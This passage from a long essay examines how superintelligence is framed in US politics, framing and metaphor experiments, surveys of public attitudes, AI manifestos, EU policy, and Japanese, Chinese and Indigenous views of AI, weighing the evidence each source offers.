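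Trump has since gone beyond the text, posting on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In November he said the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

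### Attacks on the people asking for a slowdown

The gendered attacks came in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Mother Jones describes them in an article openly hostile to the administration. The New York Post ran a story linking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others to effective altruism, which it presented as a movement of "woke elitists" who believe in open borders and genderless pronouns. The activist Chris Rufo then declared that no committee with a "they/them" on it would make good decisions, which he jokingly called the "Iron Law of Genderfluidity".

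A second Post story, about Soares, reported that his partner is a well-known sex writer who sells adult content online and goes to sex parties. According to Mother Jones, the story barely discussed his work. Soares's private life has no bearing on whether his argument about superintelligence is sound.

The officials whom Mother Jones quotes attacked their opponents' loyalty and motives. The Pentagon's posts set "Americanism" against effective altruism and promised dominance. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the research office, said on Fox News that a "coordinated campaign" was scaring people into decisions that would benefit established companies, and compared some of its ideas to those of a death cult. Trump called the warnings a hoax and the people behind them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The remarks about pronouns and sex came from newspapers and activists, not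 these officials, although both groups targeted the same people.

Fred Turner, a historian of media at Stanford, told Mother Jones that Trump turns policy arguments into name-calling, where he can assert "a kind of machismo", and that a show of masculine dominance frightens enemies and recruits allies. This is plausible, but Turner offers no evidence that the strategy won anyone over on AI.

Rufo's joke comes closer to an undisguised gendered framing than anything else in this debate. It uses the coded traits described in the first section, associating committees and caution with "they/them" and contrasting them with a strong leader. Nearly all the targets were men, which shows that the coding was based on their position, not their sex. The joke also repeats the genetic fallacy, more crudely than usual. Pinker called the fear of AI an alpha-male projection, but he also gave reasons to think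 a machine wouldn't want power. The Post and Rufo, as quoted, gave no reason to think the machines are safe.

Michael's charge about money could be true, and it can be checked. He thinks the warnings would bring in rules that protect big companies from competition. O'Sullivan, on the other side of politics, thinks the warnings help the companies avoid rules. At most one of them can be right about the main effect. Hinton told NDTV that the companies say they want regulation but oppose almost any specific rule proposed, and Konstantinou notes that many of them resisted a California safety bill. This fits O'Sullivan's account better than Michael's, though a company might fight a bill in California and still welcome a federal licence that its rivals couldn't afford.

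### The administration's case

The administration also makes an argument that doesn't rely on gender. In his June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump attributes America's lead in AI to its talent and its refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, and pointed to American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. Trump opposes a slowdown on the grounds that China would take the lead.

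The argument about China is serious because an American pause would leave the world no safer if a Chinese laboratory built the same dangerous system in the meantime with weaker safeguards. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

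In the same interview, however, Bessent said that China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. If that lag carries over to AI itself, the United States could slow down for some months without losing its lead. The lag may not carry over, because Chinese firms have also rented computing power abroad, which led the Commerce Department to tighten its restrictions in November. The larger problem is that the argument holds only if the winner of the race can control what it has built. People who want a slowdown deny this, and if they are right, there is no advantage in coming first.

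### Guardrails in Shenzhen

In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington the next day, Trump told reporters that the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Two months earlier, he had said that he was the only guardrail AI needed. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the plan for joint guardrails a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and notes that he gave no details.

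Chinese state media described the meeting differently. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the government news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Xinhua's sentence has no strong leader in it, and it uses the term "AI", although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both men had agreed in September to say "super intelligence". One sentence from a state agency cannot support any conclusion about Chinese culture, and a government that answers to no electorate has its own reasons for not specifying which humans would be in control.

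Bessent gave the most concrete version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has said how this would work, who would check it, which operations count as major or how much involvement is enough. As it stands, an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it would satisfy Bessent's condition.

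## Do framings change what people think and what governments do?

Almost everyone in this dispute assumes that framings affect what people think and do. Critics fear that depictions of rulers and heroes mislead the public, campaigners argue over whether to talk about extinction or jobs, and the White House renamed AI partly to change how officials approach it. Experiments can test this assumption on readers but not on governments, so there is usually less evidence about effects on policy.

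### One word in a crime report

In a framing experiment, such as Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, researchers randomly assign people to read different wordings. The groups should therefore be similar in age, politics and temperament, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

For *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast and the other as a virus, with identical statistics. Enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, was proposed by 74 per cent of students who read the beast version and 56 per cent of those who read the virus version. The rest mostly wanted reforms such as better schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 15 students named the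 metaphor, and the great majority named the crime figures.

The effect appeared again in a second sample of 253 people, who read reports that differed by one noun (71 per cent against 54). It disappeared when people only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. In a related task, where people chose what to investigate next, the metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor gives readers a structure into which they fit the information that follows.

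*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments that found no such effect. They used the format of *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), in which people choose from five listed policies, and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". In the two experiments that measured opinion beforehand, reading about crime increased support for enforcement regardless of the wording. The first three experiments had about 250 people each, too few to detect a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. It also found no difference between the three wordings.

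Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. People who rated it in 2011 leaned towards calling it enforcement, while those who rated it in 2014 leaned towards calling it reform. The result depends on how this policy is classified. In the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments, among people who read the original report, counting neighbourhood watch as enforcement means that 58 per cent of those who read about crime as a virus put an enforcement policy first, against 52 per cent of those who read about it as a beast. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. If neighbourhood watch counts as reform, the same data put the beast readers about five points ahead.

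Thibodeau and Boroditsky then dropped the ambiguous policy and asked 521 new people to choose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read that crime was a beast and 53.4 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. If the wording had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent cutoff. They reported a result that met the cutoff using a different test, which counted how many answers matched the metaphor. In the same experiment, 70.7 per cent of Republicans and 48.8 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors. Four years earlier, in 2011, they had written that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the difference between the parties.

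In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) repeated the original experiment with 115 people and called the replication a success. But they had to leave out the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of measure and use a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction.

Summaries of many experiments also point to a small effect. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* put the average advantage of metaphorical over literal wording at a correlation of r = 0.07, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes. The figure rose to 0.42 when a single, novel metaphor came early in a message and described something familiar. Superintelligence, unlike crime, is unfamiliar to everyone, so metaphors for it probably don't meet all these conditions. Brugman, Burgers and Vis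 (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, found that metaphorical ideas moved political opinion more than metaphorical words did. If that holds for AI, the idea of a race affects opinion more than an isolated word such as "dominance" or "godfather".

### Five headlines about extinction

Researchers have directly tested one framing dispute about AI. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the complaint that talk of extinction "hijacks" the conversation and draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

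In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Each participant saw either five about catastrophe, five about present harms, five about benefits or, in the control group, none. Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall.

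The results are less clear than the title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the complaint predicts. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, some will appear true by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed significance (p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. The evidence therefore leans against distraction but doesn't rule out a small effect.

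The control group is also a weak point. Its members read nothing, so comparing them with the catastrophe group can't separate the effect of reading about catastrophe from the effect of reading about AI at all. Steen and colleagues had found that merely reading about crime changed people's views. Respondents also rated the impact of existential risks about as highly as that of present harms, which is strange if they took the question literally and suggests that a ten-point scale doesn't capture what people think about the end of the world.

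The experiments show that a few minutes' reading does not reliably lower readers' concern. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from them that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is broader than they support. Critics are also worried about research money and legislators' time. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but an official with limited time has to choose among them. Bristow and colleagues note that people on the other side dispute whether resources are imbalanced at all. Budgets and parliamentary records would be better evidence on that than another survey.

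Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who come from advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. They report that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think present harms are more likely. These results help campaigners choose messages, but a more persuasive message can still describe a smaller danger.

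### What Americans compare AI to

Experiments show how people respond to framings that researchers supply, while *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected people's own metaphors for AI. About 12,000 Americans completed the sentence "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024, and the researchers sorted the answers into 20 types using clustering software and their own judgement. The most common were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Robots made up 8 per cent, including mentions of the Terminator. About 1 per cent compared AI to a god.

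None of the 20 types is a ruler, a rival or a race. The answers suggest that the images critics object to did not dominate how people thought about the AI products they used. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Cheng and colleagues asked how AI works, and many people who call a chatbot a calculator might still picture a superintelligence as a tyrant.

Comparing AI to a god comes closest to picturing it as a ruler, and people who made this comparison tended to trust AI more. This fits poorly with the view that exalted images of AI mainly spread fear. These images were also not limited to white men. People of colour compared AI to a god or a genie significantly more often than white people did, while white people more often compared it to a search engine.

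Cheng and colleagues could predict trust moderately well from such answers. Demographic facts and frequency of AI use explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and how warm, competent and human-like they were, raised this to 21 per cent. But each person answered only once, so the study can't show whether seeing AI as a friend makes people trust it or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions.

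Their data could also help to show whether people picture AI as male, which they didn't study. To score how human-like a comparison was, they used a language model to estimate how likely "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", relative to "it". They added "he" and "she" together, so the score doesn't distinguish male from female. The dataset is public, so someone could separate the two. Anyone doing so would first have to allow for bias in the model, since Guilbeault and Desikan found that such models skew abstract terms towards the masculine.

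Over the survey period, people's comparisons became 41 per cent warmer, 34 per cent more human-like and slightly less competent. People can feel warmly towards a chatbot and still worry about AI as a whole. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which covers surveys from 2022 and 2023, summarises earlier polls of the American public. When pollsters asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI, more people consistently chose concern. People worried about lost jobs and threats to human existence, but were optimistic about some medical and criminal justice uses. When pollsters also offered "equally excited and concerned", a substantial share chose it, so the share counted as more concerned depends partly on the answers a poll offers.

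### Women, men and trust

In Cheng and colleagues' survey, as in earlier ones, women trusted AI less than men did and were less willing to use it. Men more often compared AI to a teacher, a search engine or a computer. Women and non-binary people, whom Cheng and colleagues grouped together, more often compared it to a robot or a genie, and their comparisons on average portrayed AI as less warm and less competent but more human-like.

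Across the whole sample, people who gave more human-like comparisons trusted AI slightly more, so women's more human-like comparisons can't explain why they trusted it less. The lower warmth and competence in women's comparisons fit the gap better, but they come close to restating it, because people naturally describe things they distrust as cold. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of trust. If women use AI tools less often, that might account for part of the gap, though people also avoid tools they don't trust.

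Cheng and colleagues suggest social and cultural reasons why women might see objects as more human, and they call for further research into the causes. Experience is one explanation that has little to do with framing. As O'Gieblyn noted, deepfake pornography almost always shows women, which gives them a sound reason to trust the technology less. A researcher could test this by asking people about deepfakes and other harms they have experienced, then checking whether women and men with similar experiences still differ in how much they trust it.

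The result is evidence against the essentialist idea that women naturally picture AI as a carer, since men in this sample pictured it more warmly. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because trust in today's products is different from fear of a takeover. Someone could distrust a chatbot because she thinks it is unintelligent, and for the same reason not see it as dangerous.

### A ruler or a carer

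These studies give only indirect support to the claim that masculine-coded pictures of superintelligence change opinion, because none of them varies whether a superintelligence is described as a ruler or a carer. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger, and Cheng and colleagues didn't vary anything.

Testing whether framings change views of superintelligence would be harder than testing crime metaphors by swapping "beast" for "virus". Calling a machine a mother implies that it wants to look after people, while calling it a conqueror implies that it doesn't, so readers who then differ about the danger may be responding sensibly to different information. The researcher would have to state the same facts in every version, for instance that the machine can outdo people at nearly everything and that its makers are unsure of its goals. A neutral version would show which metaphor changed readers'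 views. The researcher would also need to decide before collecting data whether a proposal such as an international inspection agency counts as control or as care, to avoid repeating the dispute over how to classify neighbourhood watch.

Such an experiment would need about 610 people for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an eight-point gap, like the one between patrols and schools, and about 1,570 for a five-point gap. A study with 100 people for each version could easily miss a real effect of either size.

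### Three manifestos

Research on policy usually relies on reading documents. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three: a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded; Marc Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy that Gebru's institute, DAIR, published in 2022. It treats each as an example of an imaginary and examines its picture of the future, its values, its view of technology and how much room it leaves for human choice.

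MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR make very different recommendations. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an internationally coordinated "off switch" that could halt development. Andreessen expects abundance and wants markets free of regulators, whom he regards as the main obstacle. DAIR thinks AI will deepen existing inequality unless the people affected take part in designing it. It wants researchers to pay those people for their contribution and to accept that sometimes the right decision is not to build.

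Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three manifestos present the future as fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, which narrows the options policymakers consider. Calling this fatalism seems a little unfair, since a doctor who says an infection will kill an untreated patient isn't a fatalist. It is more useful to ask whether the prediction is right. The criticism that each manifesto offers only one remedy is stronger.

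Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose one manifesto for each camp, and people write manifestos to sound unlike their opponents. Bristow and colleagues looked at the wider debate between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms. They found that both groups support many of the same policy proposals, so a person's view of the future evidently doesn't determine which laws they will support.

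Oldenburg and Papyshev find similar assumptions in official texts. Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which they read as a belief that more computing power means more danger. But officials may have chosen computing power because it is easy to measure before a model exists. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

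### The word "extinction" in a Commission speech

The European Commission is the case critics cite most readily. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 13 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the statement's key phrase in her annual speech to the European Parliament. According to ANSA (2023), an Italian news agency, she did so while calling for a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel.

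AlgorithmWatch notes in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that Commission documents from 2021 never mentioned societal collapse among the risks of AI. The campaign group thinks the industry planted the idea to divert attention. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the speech as evidence that the story of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions".

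Von der Leyen quoted the warning in her speech to justify proposing a global panel, but that doesn't show that the warning caused the proposal. She might have wanted a panel anyway and chosen the most striking recent quotation to support it. ChatGPT's release between the 2021 documents and the speech also gave the Commission a separate reason to say something new about AI. Drafts of the speech would help test whether the warning mattered. If officials were already discussing a panel before May 2023, the warning affected at most how she argued for it. The warning can't explain the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. A scientific panel also wouldn't necessarily neglect present harms, since the climate panel studies current damage as well as future warming.

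Bareis and colleagues' other evidence is mixed. In October 2024 the Commission made Yoshua Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe, chair of a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Bengio shared the Turing Award, so his expertise would explain the choice. Bareis and colleagues add that Thiel and Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped bring the extinction agenda to the centre of American policymaking. That is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto, or with Trump's description of the warnings as a hoax. Bareis and colleagues' own research examines the assumptions in 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, and does not test whether any official acted on them.

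People who think framings influence policy have a better example in California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable for catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety, which wrote the warning, also helped draft the bill, so the link between the two is direct. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

In Washington, Biden's reporting rules ended when Trump, a Republican, took office, though the arguments about extinction were much the same as when Biden signed the order.

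## Do people outside the West picture superintelligence differently?

Most participants in the framing experiments lived in the United States or Britain, so the results can't show whether people elsewhere picture superintelligence as a ruler or a rival. Critics who call these pictures Western often assume that people elsewhere picture it differently, and point to Japanese robot heroes, Chinese ideas of harmony, Indigenous kinship or the southern African ethic of ubuntu. Very little of this material is about superintelligence. Most of it concerns robots or existing AI, and someone who likes a friendly robot might still dread a superintelligence.

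### The whiteness of AI

Cave and Dihal (2020) argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that the English-speaking West mostly imagines intelligent machines as White, which they capitalise to mean the ethnicity rather than the colour.

They start by showing that people can see a machine as having a race. In an experiment they cite, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tinted pictures of a humanoid robot to match Black or White skin and asked what race it was. Between 53 and 70 per cent of participants named the race that matched the tint, and 7 to 20 per cent said that race didn't apply. The question itself may have prompted people to think of the robot as having a race, but another experiment didn't require anyone to name one. Players of a video game had to shoot only armed targets, and they showed much the same bias against robots with dark colouring as against Black men.

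Cave and Dihal then collect examples from robots, voice assistants, stock pictures and films. A former Apple employee recalled that when he asked why his team wasn't adapting Siri to African American English, his boss replied that Apple's products were for "the premium market". The film examples include the Terminator, the androids of *Blade Runner* and the voice of HAL. But Cave and Dihal didn't count AI characters, and their stock pictures are the top results of two Google searches made on one day in April 2020. Some of those pictures show only white plastic, which is common in household appliances and may not represent race.

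Cave and Dihal conclude that film-makers choose White machines because Western culture has long credited White people with the qualities it expects of AI, namely general intelligence, fitness for the professions, and power. They think this choice can't be explained entirely by White designers unknowingly making machines that look like themselves, because the same industry has often made its aliens non-White, such as Ming the Merciless, the tyrant in *Flash Gordon*, who was drawn as an East Asian villain. Cave and Dihal also suggest that robot servants appeal to a fantasy of leisure in which White families no longer need the people of colour who now do their housework.

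The point about power comes closest to superintelligence. Cave and Dihal write that when White people imagine "being overtaken by superior beings", those beings don't look like the races White people have ranked as inferior. Ming is a problem for this claim. He rules a planet and grew out of "Yellow Peril" stories about Asians overrunning the West, so White audiences could evidently imagine a non-White conqueror. Cave and Dihal might reply that such villains were cruel and cunning rather than truly superior. To settle this, a researcher would have to list powerful non-human characters and have people who don't know the theory rate each one's intelligence.

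Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not oppression. That describes the technology fairly, but Cave and Dihal are writing about how people portray it. Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) is more sympathetic and asks them to consider how whiteness combines with gender and the many ways people script it. Others have complained that the pair overlook the range of characters in films such as *Ex Machina*. Cave and Dihal mention its White heroine, Ava, but her inventor also keeps Kyoko, a silent robot servant played by a Japanese-born actress.

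Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, answered that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White characters can play any part, while a character of colour has to represent a whole race and gets only the parts that fit its stereotype. Kyoko fits this description. But if a White robot and an Asian robot in a servant's role both support the theory, Cave and Dihal need to say what would count against it. A count showing that non-White machines play as wide a range of parts as White ones would be evidence against it.

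Bostrom's superintelligence has no face or voice, so the argument can apply to it only through the qualities it is supposed to have. The argument is also about the English-speaking West, but that doesn't mean people elsewhere imagine superintelligence differently. Cave and Dihal later edited *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection based on four years of research into how different cultures see intelligent machines. According to its publisher's description, Hollywood stories dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West "and beyond", so someone in Lagos or Jakarta may have learned what a robot uprising looks like from the same film as someone in Ohio.

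### Japan's friendly robots

Japan is the usual contrast to the West. In *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, recalls that childhood cartoons made him and his friends want to become bionic superheroes. The Japanese city of Niiza has registered the robot hero Astro Boy as a resident. Many writers attribute this affection to Shinto, Japan's native religion, in which spirits called *kami* can live in natural objects. On this view, Japanese people find it easy to believe that a machine has a spirit, a belief scholars call animism. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has borrowed the word *kami* for a proposed kind of AI.

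The early history doesn't fit this explanation well. Čapek's Czech robot play *R.U.R.* opened in Tokyo in 1923, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Short, Strange Life of the First Friendly Robot*. The biologist Makoto Nishimura disliked its picture of artificial people as slaves. In response, he built Gakutensoku, a giant machine driven by compressed air, whose face could express feelings. It toured Asia before it vanished. Nishimura had studied in New York and was interested in theories of evolution that emphasised mutual aid. His friendly robot owed at least as much to modern biology as to ancient religion.

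Japanese people could be afraid of robots too. In 1970 the engineer Masahiro Mori described the uncanny valley, his name for the eerie feeling people get from a robot that looks almost human. Japanese engineers worked hard to remove the features that caused it, which would have been unnecessary if the Japanese public had been naturally at ease with machines. When a historian asked Mori and the android designer Hiroshi Ishiguro about Shinto in 2017, both dismissed it as an explanation. Mori did talk about his work in Buddhist terms, so Buddhism may have had some influence, though foreigners usually point to Shinto. Kemiksiz (2019), in *Materials of Imagination*, treats beliefs as one of several influences on Japanese humanoid robots, along with science fiction, facts and taste.

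Japan's government has had economic and social reasons to promote the friendly robot. The American Interest's *Robots of the Rising Sun* (2010) describes Innovation 25, a plan that set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. Officials hoped the industry would lift the country out of recession and help preserve the traditional extended family. Some scholars think that writers who trace the robots to ancient animism are repeating the government's branding of Japan as a robot kingdom. The plan also complicates the use of Japan as an alternative to a masculine picture of AI, because it was meant to support traditional families, and a leading robot designer, Tomotaka Takahashi, predicted that well over half of future humanoid robots would be female.

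None of these robots is a superintelligence, so even if the animist explanation were correct, it would explain why people welcome robots into their homes but not what they would think of one that could run the country.

### Chinese philosophers and "harmony"

Chinese philosophers have written about superintelligence more directly. Bing Song, who heads the Berggruen Institute's China Center, edited the 2021 collection *Intelligence and Wisdom*, in which several of them respond to AI. She has argued that Chinese thinkers are less alarmed than Western ones because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't set humans above everything else, and because the ancient *Book of Changes* treats constant change as normal. Her argument fits Cave's explanation of who fears superior machines, since people who never ranked humans highest have less reason to fear being surpassed.

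Safety researchers fear more than humanity's loss of rank. A machine that took over farmland or power stations would starve even people who had no interest in being supreme. A modest view of humanity's place might make being overtaken easier to accept, but it wouldn't make the machine safer.

Chinese philosophers also disagree with one another. Zhao Tingyang, best known for reviving the idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", as a model for world order, has warned that a self-aware superintelligence could end human history. An older warning appears in the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism. A gardener who waters his plants by hand refuses a device that would do it a hundred times faster because, he says, people who use cunning machines end up with cunning hearts. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the Chinese novelist Liu Cixin imagines a universe in which civilisations destroy any other that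 reveals itself, as a precaution. Liu's superior beings are aliens rather than AI, but they are at least as ruthless as anything Bostrom describes.

A writer can therefore find a Chinese tradition of harmony with machines only by leaving out much of what Chinese people have written. "Eastern harmony" is as much a stereotype as "Western dominance", and each is defined mostly by its contrast with the other. Drawing that contrast is essentialist, even when the writer admires the East.

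Philosophers' views of AI can also differ from their governments'. China's 2017 national plan for AI aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, an ambition US officials would recognise. In 2019 a government committee published eight principles for AI, including "harmony and friendliness", which came first, and a requirement that AI be "controllable". Building a "harmonious society" was an official slogan in the 2000s, and Chinese internet users soon began calling deleted posts "harmonised". An official who praises harmony may mean that people should live well together, or that they should stop arguing with the government.

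### Control or connection?

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Their theory is that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as part of their surroundings and open to influence from them. They expected African Americans to combine the two views. Each participant read about one imagined future AI, such as one that ran a home, taught, or protected wildlife, then rated how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected with it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

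| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

The Chinese group cared less about control than the others, but still thought it important and rated it almost as highly as connection. The groups differed more on connection, where the gap between the Chinese and European American groups (1.20) was more than twice the gap in control (0.49). Cultural group accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in answers about connection, but only 5 per cent for control. Both groups wanted control and the Chinese group also wanted a relationship, so it would be wrong to say that Westerners want control and Chinese people want harmony instead.

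Participants also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI. In the Chinese group, 82 per cent chose an AI with feelings, compared with 24 per cent of European Americans, and 76 per cent chose one with autonomy, compared with 28 per cent of European Americans. Some 52 per cent of the Chinese group preferred an AI that deals with people on its own terms to one that deals with them on theirs, compared with 20 per cent of each American group.

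These differences are striking, but the Chinese participants were also about nine years younger on average than the European Americans and had higher positions on the income scale, and 70 per cent of them were men, against 46 per cent. The differences in the answers remained when Ge and colleagues allowed for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. People in some countries also avoid the ends of a rating scale, which could explain part of the gap in control but not the gap in connection, because there the Chinese average lies on the other side of the midpoint. Ge and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that they don't know whether stated preferences predict how people treat real AI.

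The main limit of Ge and colleagues' study as evidence about superintelligence is its choice of scenarios. They suggest that Americans' view of the self leads them to fear being dominated by machines, and cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example of that fear, but they didn't ask anybody about domination. A person who wants a spontaneous, affectionate tutor for her children may also want a reliable off switch on a superintelligent system.

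Opinion polls cover many more countries, but their questions are vaguer. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Opinions shifted suddenly after the release of ChatGPT but have changed little since 2023.

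The idea of a gentler East does not explain this enthusiasm well, because the enthusiastic countries share no philosophy of harmony. They include countries in Latin America, which is mostly Christian and has no Confucian or Shinto tradition, as well as Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, and Thailand, which is mostly Buddhist. Economic growth might be a better explanation, since people who have seen technology arrive along with higher wages have reason to expect more of the same. Trust in government might also play a part. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Southeast Asians are consistently both the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate it.

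The regional pattern also has exceptions. In the 25-country survey *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), about half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, similar to the shares in the United States and Italy. In South Korea, 16 per cent were. These polls cover AI in daily life, so their results are a poor guide to how people in each country picture superintelligence.

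### Machines as relatives

Joi Ito also wrote a manifesto, *Resisting Reduction*, against the belief that computers will soon be able to model and solve everything. *Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018), whose authors are Hawaiian, Plains Cree and Lakota, argues that the manifesto didn't go far enough because it still put human well-being at the centre. The paper proposes asking instead whether AI belongs in the "circle of relationships" that already includes animals, rivers and stones.

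The historian Noelani Arista draws on the Hawaiian story of Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body grew into the taro plant. His younger brother's descendants care for the plant as an elder relative, and it feeds them. Arista proposes treating AI the same way, and objects to treating it as a tool or slave that enriches its makers, because such one-sided power also upsets the balance between humans. The artist Suzanne Kite draws on the Lakota view that stones are ancestors who can speak and want to help. Computers are made from minerals, so a relationship with AI includes a relationship with the mines. In Lakota thought, humans can't create spirits, and she asks whether the machines already contain them.

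Archer Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, writes about superintelligence most directly. He isn't worried about "rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", but about anonymous ones that governments and companies will use to pursue the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. This is close to Konstantinou's fear that alignment will work and leave great power in a few hands. Pechawis doesn't explain why rogue AI doesn't worry him, and an AI could be dangerous in both ways. He would like Indigenous people to build their own AI, but notes that they make up about 5 per cent of Canada's population and 2 per cent of the United States', so even at best they would build a tiny fraction of the world's systems.

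Pechawis also reports evidence against his own proposal. At a dinner party of mostly Native friends, he suggested accepting AI as kin, and most were opposed, some vehemently. One wrote afterwards that AI had already advanced as an "exploitative, capitalist technology". The Cree language expert Keith Goulet told him that he would accept an AI as a relative "with a proviso", and contrasted how he would treat a baby giraffe with how he would treat his own grandchild. Goulet thought many Cree people would refuse altogether.

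Relatives often restrain each other, so treating a machine as kin need not mean giving up control of it. A family can love an uncle and still take away his car keys. The harder question is whether the machine would keep its side. Lewis and colleagues quote the Dakota thinker Vine Deloria Jr., who wanted humans to seek covenants with other forms of life "on a mutually agreeable basis". Both parties must honour a covenant for it to work, and a superintelligence might find it easy to break one. Safety researchers are trying to work out how to build a machine that would keep its commitments.

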